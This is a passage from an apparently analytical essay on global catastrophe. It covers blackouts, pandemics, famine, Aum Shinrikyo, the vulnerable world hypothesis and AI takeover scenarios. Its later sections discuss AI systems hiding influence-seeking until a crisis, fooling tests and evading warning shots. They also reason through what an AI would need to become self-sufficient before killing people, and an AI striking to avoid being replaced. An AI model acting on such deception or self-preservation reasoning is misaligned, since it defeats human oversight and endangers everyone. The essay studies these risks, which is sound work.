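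The studies suggest that a regional blackout is plausible and a longer one possible, especially if the fast part of the pulse damages many power stations. They don't support expecting the whole country to lose power for a year. In the examples from the Commission and EPRI, a single pulse covers only 4 to 8 million square kilometres, or roughly 3% to 5% of the world's land. Countries outside that area could send food and transformers if they were not also at war.

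### What if essential workers stay at home?

A pandemic could cause some of the same failures without breaking any equipment. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) argues that if a disease were deadly and contagious enough, the people who supply food, water, power and policing might refuse to go to work. Many more people could then die from the loss of these services. The paper's main remedy is to stockpile reusable protective equipment, such as high-quality respirators, so essential workers can do their jobs safely.

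American planners assumed in 2006 that up to 40% of workers might be absent during the worst weeks of an influenza pandemic. To see why the exact share matters, suppose a city needs ten control rooms. Each has ten qualified operators and needs at least four of them, and each operator is absent independently of the others.

| Share of operators absent | Chance that one control room can run | Chance that all ten can run |
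|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 57% |
| 50% | 83% | 15% |
| 70% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |

A modest rise in absence can therefore turn a strained city into one that no longer works. Real managers would limit the harm by moving people between control rooms, but frightened workers are also likely to stay away at the same time, which would add to it. In the spring of 2020 New York's grid operator had some of its staff live at its control centres to keep them from catching Covid-19. That works for a few dozen people in a control room, but it would be much harder for the drivers, shop workers and farmhands who keep a country fed.

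If workers are staying home only out of fear, the services can restart soon after they return, because the equipment still works. If the disease has killed them, somebody has to train replacements, and some of the people who could have taught them are dead too.

### Feeding people without industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded, studies how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe. One scenario it studies is a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. Crops would still have sunlight and fertile soil, but factories would no longer make fertiliser and pesticides, and tractors would eventually run out of fuel.

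*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields would fall if farms lost their industrial inputs. It uses a statistical model of how yields depend on climate, soil and farm inputs. In the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, modelled yields fell by between 15% and 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks were gone, they fell by between 35% and 48%. The losses were largest where farming is most industrialised, including much of Europe and the Americas, and small in most African countries.

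These losses are much smaller than the 90% fall in the worst case of the nuclear famine study. People eat only a little over half of the world's crop calories directly, and most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. If people ate those crops instead, even half the normal harvest might in theory feed nearly everyone. But the surplus would often be far from the hungry, with little fuel to carry it. Denkenberger and his colleagues have therefore proposed emergency shortwave radio to tell people what to do, vehicles that run on gas made from wood, and cargo ships with sails. Nobody has tried any of these on the scale needed.

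*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which the United States can grow nothing outdoors but keeps all its people, factories and power stations. Its large food reserves would give it time to start making food by other means. The author acknowledges that an instantaneous loss of agriculture is unrealistic, and that a war would also damage infrastructure. The case still shows how much depends on industry. A country could use its factories to make food if it lost its harvests, or farm if it lost its factories, but it could do neither if it lost both.

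### Two recent failures

On 19 July 2024 the computer-security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. There is no established death toll. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Most were working again within about a week.

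The CrowdStrike failure was almost simultaneous across the world, which makes it a better model of a global attack than a storm. But it was otherwise mild. Electricity and phones still worked, more than 99% of Windows computers were unaffected, and the company could tell everyone what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was deeper but confined to one area. At 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal, with nearly 60 million people, lost all power. Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025) reports that generators supplying power equal to 60% of Spain's demand at the time disconnected within five seconds. An expert panel convened by Europe's association of grid operators later traced the blackout to a combination of faults in the system's voltage control. According to Digital Substation, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. UKERC's *Reflections From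 the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a preprint, cites eight reported deaths but finds that the true number was probably higher. It compares deaths in the week of the blackout with the number expected, allowing for temperature and holidays. In Spain, about 167 more people than expected died over the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and women aged 85 or over were particularly affected. Portugal had no clear excess. A separate estimate for Spain was 147 excess deaths over three days, with a range that included zero.

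The Iberian blackout ended before the shops were empty and before most people had gone a day without water. Its death toll is therefore no evidence of how many people would die from thirst, disease and hunger, which would cause most of the deaths in a long blackout. Extending Spain's rate of 167 deaths every 16 hours to a full year gives about 90,000 deaths, or 0.2% of the population, but this figure leaves out those later causes.

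### Who would come to help?

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the grid operators' own account, says that the Iberian blackout caused no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe's power system. France and Morocco could therefore send electricity through their connections with Spain to help it restart. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a connection between systems doesn't establish that a failure in one will bring down the others.

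Local disasters are a poor guide to a global one mainly because they receive help from outside. The EMP Commission calls this the "edge effect". After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, other states sent transformers to rebuild the local grid. Andrew seriously damaged only about 165 square miles (430 square kilometres), but the whole country was short of transformers for a year because overseas manufacturers needed six months to build new ones.

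Suppose a country has 50 equal regions with one repair crew each, and a storm cuts power to one region. If each of the other 49 sends half its workers, the damaged region has the equivalent of 25.5 crews. Say they finish the repairs in two weeks. If the same damage happens in all 50 regions at once, no region can spare workers, and each needs 51 weeks to make the repairs with its own crew. The blackout would then last far longer than the food in the warehouses.

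The real difference could be smaller, because extra crews eventually get in one another's way, or larger, because the regions would be competing for the same spare parts and the factories that make them would have no power. We can infer very little about a worldwide blackout from how long it took to restore power after past ones. In the blackout of August 2003, which Graham described at the 2008 hearing, power came back within two days because nothing in the system was damaged and much of the country still had electricity.

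### What would make a collapse permanent?

Even a worldwide power outage lasting years would probably leave many survivors. Well over 600 million people live without electricity today. Many of them farm by hand, though they may still depend on imported food, medicine or fertiliser. They are also among the hardest people to reach with a weapon. Sudden loss of capacity could therefore be enough to cause a global catastrophe, but it is unlikely to cause extinction.

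Recovery depends on whether people can repair their systems faster than they lose the ability to repair them. Suppose that repair crews begin by restoring 5% of the damaged systems each week, but that 10% of the remaining workers leave or die every week. In the second week they restore 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The total approaches

5% ÷ 10% = 50%

so half of the damage remains however long the crews continue. If they lost only 4% of their workers each week, they could finish in about 40 weeks. The best use of the first power and food to become available may therefore be to support the repair workers and their families.

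A stall in repairs need not be permanent, because survivors could train new crews, use simpler equipment or start again in places with good farmland. They would have books, and huge amounts of refined metal in abandoned cities. They would have less coal and oil within easy reach than people did in 1800, which might slow a second industrial revolution, but they would already know about electricity and germs. It is hard to know how much practical skill they would lose, since no industrial society has had to rebuild without help from another.

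Several things could turn a long setback into an existential catastrophe. The survivors might be too few or too scattered to recover, like the small groups discussed earlier, or a second disaster might strike before they had rebuilt. They might also regain only part of what they had lost and never progress further. The most direct cause would be an actor that still functioned after everyone else had lost electricity and communications, and that prevented them from rebuilding. Such an actor could make the loss permanent without killing the survivors, but it would need its own electricity, spare parts and labour to avoid failing too.

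## Who could do it, and would they survive?

An actor that wrecks the systems everyone depends on may also lose its own supplies. How much that risk deters an actor depends on its goals and how badly it needs other people. States have most of the means to cause mass death, and they also have a great deal to lose. A few small groups have wanted mass death but lacked the means. A future AI system might have both the means and a motive, but at first it would need people to keep it running.

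### States

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group or individual outside government has ever had one. Some states might also be able to carry out the deliberate heating described earlier. But no government has an obvious reason to kill its own population along with everyone else's, so the danger from states comes mostly from fear and error.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains how fear could be enough to start a nuclear war. Early in the Cold War, American plans leaned towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could reliably retaliate, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find, and striking first became much less attractive. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might have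 escaped almost unharmed, so each would have had to worry that the other was about to strike, and that fear could have led to all-out war even if both governments wanted peace.

Such a war would still be an attack on an enemy, not on humanity. Neutral countries and the attacker would suffer mainly from the famine afterwards. The prospect of famine at home should restrain a government, but only if its leaders know about it, and Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter.

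States also make mistakes with weapons they don't fully understand. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because a form of lithium they had assumed would not react contributed most of the energy. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A state might therefore knowingly accept a small chance of killing everyone, even if nobody in its government wanted that.

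### People who want mass death

A person or group that seeks mass death may not want human extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. The same aim can come from different motives. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* lists apocalyptic religion, the belief that nature would be better off without people, and the wish to end all suffering. It says that RISE, a small 1970s Chicago group, wanted to destroy humanity.

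As far as anyone knows, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put more effort into causing mass death than any other group. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult to a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. One of its leaders estimated its wealth at about $1.5 billion.

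Asahara at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, Asahara hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and bring down the Japanese government. He was planning an apocalyptic war that the cult would survive, not human extinction.

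Some of the cult's weapons projects were fantasies. Members studied earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and the cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Its biological programme was more serious, but it also failed. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of what they believed to be botulinum toxin from trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms. In 1993 they tried anthrax, but they had a vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them for two years.

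The chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 cult members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing at least seven. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, partly to disrupt police raids they knew were coming. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) gives the toll as 14 dead and nearly 6,000 injured. The attack could have been much worse if an accident had not shut down the plant the cult had built to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. The attackers used a hastily made batch instead.

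### Why did Aum fall so far short?

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with former insiders to explain the cult's failures. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the main conclusions of the first edition. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. Asahara also gave power and money to favourites who were poor judges of the science. The police were remarkably lax, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted the programmes. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a land fraud, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected an imminent search.

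Lack of skill with living organisms was another obstacle. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that biological work needs a "hands-on feel" that chemists following a familiar procedure can do without. The head of the cult's biological programme had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) adds that sound scientific judgement is difficult in a paranoid and fantasy-prone group. Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

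Aum is a single, strange case that supports two different lessons. Bleek thinks the cult would have faced several more problems after each one it failed to solve, so solving one would not have been enough. But much of the failure came from bungling that a more careful group might avoid. The cult also kept trying after every failure, and the police did not use early evidence they had.

The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people, were almost the reverse of the Aum case. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* attributes them to a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. The sender had the skill that Aum lacked but posted only small amounts to politicians and news organisations, which isn't what someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would do. After these two cases, several prominent people predicted a terrorist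 attack with mass casualties from such weapons within five or ten years, but no attack on the scale they feared followed. Very few people seem to have both the skill and the motive, and it is unclear whether that will remain true if the skill becomes common.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

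That condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are high. And people have a wide range of motives, so there are always a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" here means that at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people) dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no small group could cause extinction.

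When one attack can do more damage, civilisation is at risk even if fewer people are capable of it. In Bostrom's main example, anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A single person still couldn't destroy civilisation, because moving hundreds of bombs into hundreds of cities would be very hard, but hundreds of people might each destroy one city. If a small bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably escape. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that killed billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

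Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that a technology that makes catastrophe easy to cause is extremely unlikely ever to appear. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. Nielsen argues that nature could have missed a really easy way to cause catastrophe, because chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a weapon designer who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones. He also cites Admiral William Leahy, who said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

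Leahy's mistake shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but it doesn't make any particular black ball more likely. None of the weapons in the earlier sections would let five people kill billions with any confidence. The hypothesis is mainly about technologies nobody has invented yet, so it is hard to support or refute.

### A thousand people who could

Suppose such a technology existed. If *N* actors could use it, and each had a chance *p* of doing so in any given year, the chance of at least one attack in *T* years would be

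1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

If 1,000 actors were capable and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting in a given year, the chance of at least one acting would be about 1% a year and 39% over 50 years, even though nearly all of them would never hurt anyone.

| Capable actors | Chance that each one acts in a year | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
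| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a two-parameter model to study how long a civilisation might last once thousands or millions of people can end it. Nobody knows the value of either parameter. A tenfold error in one is easy to make, and can change the table's 39% to 5% or 99%.

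The 39% figure also depends on every serious attempt succeeding. Aum tried for years and never came close to its aims. If only one serious attempt in ten worked, the figure would fall to about 5%.

The formula also assumes that the actors are independent. Suppose we are unsure how common the motive is, and think there is a 10% chance that each actor's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average yearly risk per actor is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of an attack within 50 years is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no actor would attack.

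Imitation would raise the probability. Bostrom expects a destructive act to attract more people once somebody has done it. If a failed but famous attempt after ten years doubled everyone's yearly chance of acting, the 50-year probability would rise from 39% to 59%.

Copies of an AI system are an extreme case of dependence. A thousand copies that always make the same decision count as one actor. If they had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking in a given year, their chance of attacking over 50 years would be 0.05%, but any attack would involve all thousand.

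### Does AI widen the group?

If AI can replace years of training, it could quickly increase the number of capable actors. AI systems do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but Aum's failures suggest that knowledge alone is not enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

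Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and let the other half also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

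The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

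The participants' experience suggests why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models were often wrong in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and a novice would struggle to notice such errors. Aum might have had the same trouble, although a good adviser could have told its leaders early on that their methods weren't working.

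The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few in either group finished, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory, get materials and join the steps into one project, none of which the trial required. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They add that the leading AI companies count AI-assisted biological attacks among the most important emerging risks.

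The trial also tested novices, who may not be the most worrying group. A trained biologist who lacks one skill needs much less help than an undergraduate who lacks all of them, and can tell when the help is wrong. There are far fewer such biologists than students, but in the calculation above, even an increase from 1,000 capable actors to 1,400 would raise the 50-year figure from 39% to 50%.

### Could an AI afford to kill everyone?

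Aum's leaders expected to survive, but an AI system that attacked on its own account would need to be able to keep operating without people. RAND included this ability among its four capabilities because the AI would need it to finish the killing. AI Impacts argues that the AI would need it even if everyone died at once.

Its argument starts with an AI's dependence on human labour. Power stations need people to operate them, repair them and make spare parts. Advanced AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few specialised companies at each step. Much of what these companies know exists only in the heads of their engineers, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed all these people would destroy the system that keeps it running, so if it had long-term goals, it would be irrational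 to strike before it could replace them.

A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to either test its skills first or stake its whole future on untested ones, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its aims. This seems right about a secret chip industry. But people may build much of that industry for the AI themselves, because automated factories and power stations are profitable. In *AI 2027* the robot economy grows in full view for years, and few people treat it as a warning.

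Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but they would also have to learn each particular job. Most people already have such hands, as AI Impacts points out, and still can't repair a transformer or run a chip factory. Once one robot had learned a job, though, its software could be copied to all the others, which would be a large advantage over human apprentices.

The AI could instead spare the workers it needs and persuade or force them to keep working until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the workers live all over the world and have different loyalties. The workers would also need food, water and medicine, so the AI would have to spare the people who supply them too. The attack would then no longer be an attack on everyone, and the survivors would include the people best able to sabotage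 the machines. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable avoids a revolt by hiding that it caused the plague.

A commenter on the AI Impacts essay grants that an AI would need people for "more than zero days" but says the interesting question is how many. He thinks the essay exaggerates the difficulties because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's side.

The commenter has a point, because an AI would not have to keep the whole economy running. If half of all AI chips failed every five years and the AI could manage on 1% of those it started with, it would have enough for about 33 years. Electricity is the more urgent problem, since an unattended grid would probably fail within days or weeks. But a few data centres with their own solar panels, batteries and spare parts might run for years, and they would look much less suspicious than a private chip industry. The AI could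 use those years to learn to rebuild the rest of what it needed, working from abandoned factories and technical records with nobody to interfere.

These numbers are invented, and the rebuilding might well fail. Whether an AI would take that risk depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. A trusted AI with no rival can wait until it is ready. But if an AI expects its developers to replace it next month and sees only a 5% chance of preventing that, a strike that leaves it a 20% chance of lasting could look like an improvement. The need to be self-sufficient is therefore a much stronger deterrent for a secure AI than for a desperate one.

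Molecular nanotechnology would remove the difficulty, which is one reason it matters so much in *AGI Ruin*, where it is both the weapon and the replacement for human industry. Without it, an AI would need another way to do each job. The slower scenarios seem to reflect this, since neither Sable nor Consensus-1 tries to kill everyone until robots can replace human workers.

An AI that is trying to survive therefore has to become self-sufficient before it kills everyone, or at least come close enough to take the risk. People can watch for physical signs of this, such as factories that make chips, robots and power equipment with hardly any human labour, or data centres that could run for years without deliveries.

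None of this would restrain an actor that doesn't care whether it survives. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. A person in the apocalyptic residual could supply that reason. An AI following that person's orders would need to run only until the attack was over, so watching the factories would give no warning of it.

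## Would an AI catastrophe come suddenly or gradually?

An AI that has to become self-sufficient before it attacks needs time, and people could use that time to notice the danger and respond. Some writers doubt that there would be an attack at all. They expect AI to weaken society over years, or to take over people's roles one after another, until nobody can reverse the change. People would have longer to respond to such a gradual change, but they might never see an obvious reason to act.

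### Decisive and accumulative risk

The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes comes from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

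Kasirzadeh compares the two using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. In the decisive scenario, the disturbance comes from a single superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with ours. The AI has access to nearly everything, including finance, factories and power grids, so its effects spread everywhere quickly. Each gain also makes the next one easier, since having more computing power helps the AI acquire still more. Kasirzadeh sees no limit on this growth like the one in nature, where predators that multiply too fast run out of prey.

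In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do limited damage in their own part of society. The damage in one area worsens the damage in others. Society may partly recover several times, but its ability to correct itself declines.

The decisive case depends heavily on the assumption that nothing would hold the AI back, but its need for human labour might, at least at first. The accumulative case doesn't need superintelligence, but a great many things would have to go wrong without people fixing them.

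### A sudden end with a slow cause

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens closely, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

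Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't organise a joint response because they are busy with their own crises and few people trust what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackout is as sudden as any attack in the earlier sections, although its causes go back more than ten years. So a person who expects an accumulative catastrophe can still expect the last stage to arrive without much warning.

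A short calculation, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows how gradual change can have an abrupt result. Suppose each failure in a network causes *k* further failures on average. As long as *k* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

failures, including the first.

| Further failures caused by each failure (*k*) | Average total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
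| 0.99 | 100 |
| More than 1 | Failures can multiply until little is left to fail |

If *k* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 a year, the total is still only ten after eight years, but two years later it has no limit. Someone who judged the danger by the size of recent failures would notice it very late.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Covid-19 is good evidence that a local problem can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a year or two. She explains why the collapse in her scenario would be severe but says little about what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

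### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tells a story that includes both a slow failure and a sudden one. He thinks failure will probably not match the familiar image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

In the first half of Christiano's story, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure. A police force, for example, can use trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes. Preventing crime is harder, and the number also falls if the police suppress complaints. People correct such problems for a while, but the systems eventually become too complicated to understand. Everyone may be getting richer, and there may be no moment when people agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", though he means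 something different from Bostrom's whimper.

The second half is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems they trust. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't show which systems are safe.

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems remain useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. The systems then have less to gain from behaving well. He thinks the failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would stop doing their jobs, which would make the crisis worse and lead more systems to stop. Because the same crisis changes the incentives for all of them, they could act at nearly the same time without a shared plan, causing a sudden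 catastrophe with no single actor behind it.

Christiano also worries that people may never get a clear *warning shot*, a visible, survivable failure that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. If developers are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones. Suppose ten out of 100 systems seek influence. Five of them misbehave early and their owners remove them, while the other five wait. The 95 remaining systems all have clean records, so people trust them more, even though five of them still seek influence.

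The slow phase might not last long. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that it would be unstable, because people would either use AI systems that were still mostly on their side to undo the damage or, if they had lost the power to do that, soon lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover by robots would follow fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could have changed the outcome.

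On the podcast AXRP (2021), he also compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees who do the world's work. He said people would eventually be unable to take the work back, because almost everyone doing it would oppose the change, and most of them would be AI systems.

### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that involves no attack and no AI that sets out to gain power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because both need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want.

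If AI does the work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what people need. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens happy. People could use politics to protect themselves, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make resistance difficult, because a company that insists on having humans make decisions will lose business to one that doesn't.

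In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. People could then die in large numbers even though no AI had tried to kill them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger grow but none that slows it. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, which would be very unusual historically. This is somewhat unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and Kulveit et al. discuss resistance at length. But neither shows that resistance would fail in every country, which a permanent global loss of influence would require.

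Jedlička also suggests that the resistance could be sudden. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their country might start a major conflict before any AI could do either. A gradual change in technology could then lead to an abrupt crisis caused by people.

### How well do people understand the sudden case?

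*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from cause to harm for six types of risk, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. In the main steps of its model of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI (the hazard) creates biological weapons and builds drones (the event), resulting in human extinction (the consequence).

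Chin remarks that writers on this risk seldom spell out the physical steps. They usually argue that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default, and they concentrate on not building one or on giving it the right goals, so they have less reason to develop concrete scenarios. This makes sense if prevention has to happen before the AI exists. But it leaves the step from weapons to extinction largely unexamined, and RAND's study found that step very hard to complete. The lack of concrete scenarios also gives people few specific signs to look for.

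Chin compares the sudden case to the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, and six months later the armed forces overthrew him. The election results were no evidence of whether the army was loyal. Tests of an AI's usefulness might be equally poor evidence of what it would do once it had enough power.

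Chin illustrates the gradual case with the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The crash took only minutes, though automated trading had been spreading for years. It was also a useful warning, because the damage was mostly temporary, everybody could see it, and regulators introduced new automatic trading halts within weeks.

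### Could one system pull far ahead?

Much of Christiano's disagreement with Bostrom and Yudkowsky is about how fast AI will progress. In their fastest scenarios, one AI pulls far ahead before any rival can catch up, whereas Christiano's story assumes that many capable systems are already at work throughout the economy. He grants that if progress were fast enough, failure would look more like the familiar image of a sudden takeover and would happen inside one company's laboratory.

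METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, produces a common measure of AI progress. It estimates how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks, mostly in software, that an AI completes about half the time. Its 2025 figures showed this task length doubling about every seven months since 2019, and its 2026 figures show faster growth since 2024.

The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's if both were on the same curve.

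| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |

If leader and follower double at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A small lead becomes enormous only if the doubling time falls sharply, as it would if an AI took over its own improvement. The trends show some acceleration, but nothing close to the last row, and they don't rule out a much faster phase later.

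They also measure only one kind of ability. An AI that can handle software tasks that are twice as long isn't twice as good at making weapons or running a power station. Steady progress can also have sudden consequences. An AI that can do 99 of the 100 jobs needed to make its own chips still depends on people, but it would no longer need them once it learned the last job.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that speed matters mainly in relation to control. If AI becomes more capable faster than people get better at monitoring and stopping it, the gap widens, even if progress looks smooth. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure either. A gap that stays the same may already be too wide, and a widening one may still be safe if people started with a large enough margin.

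Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai described two other ways one system could become dominant. Developers might discover a missing idea after the world had already built huge numbers of chips, and could then immediately run the new system on a vast scale. Past trends would give little warning of this. Alternatively, separate AI systems might merge because a single system could run a country's economy more efficiently. *AI 2027* ends with a merger of this kind between systems that had been close rivals.

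### Two incidents in 2026

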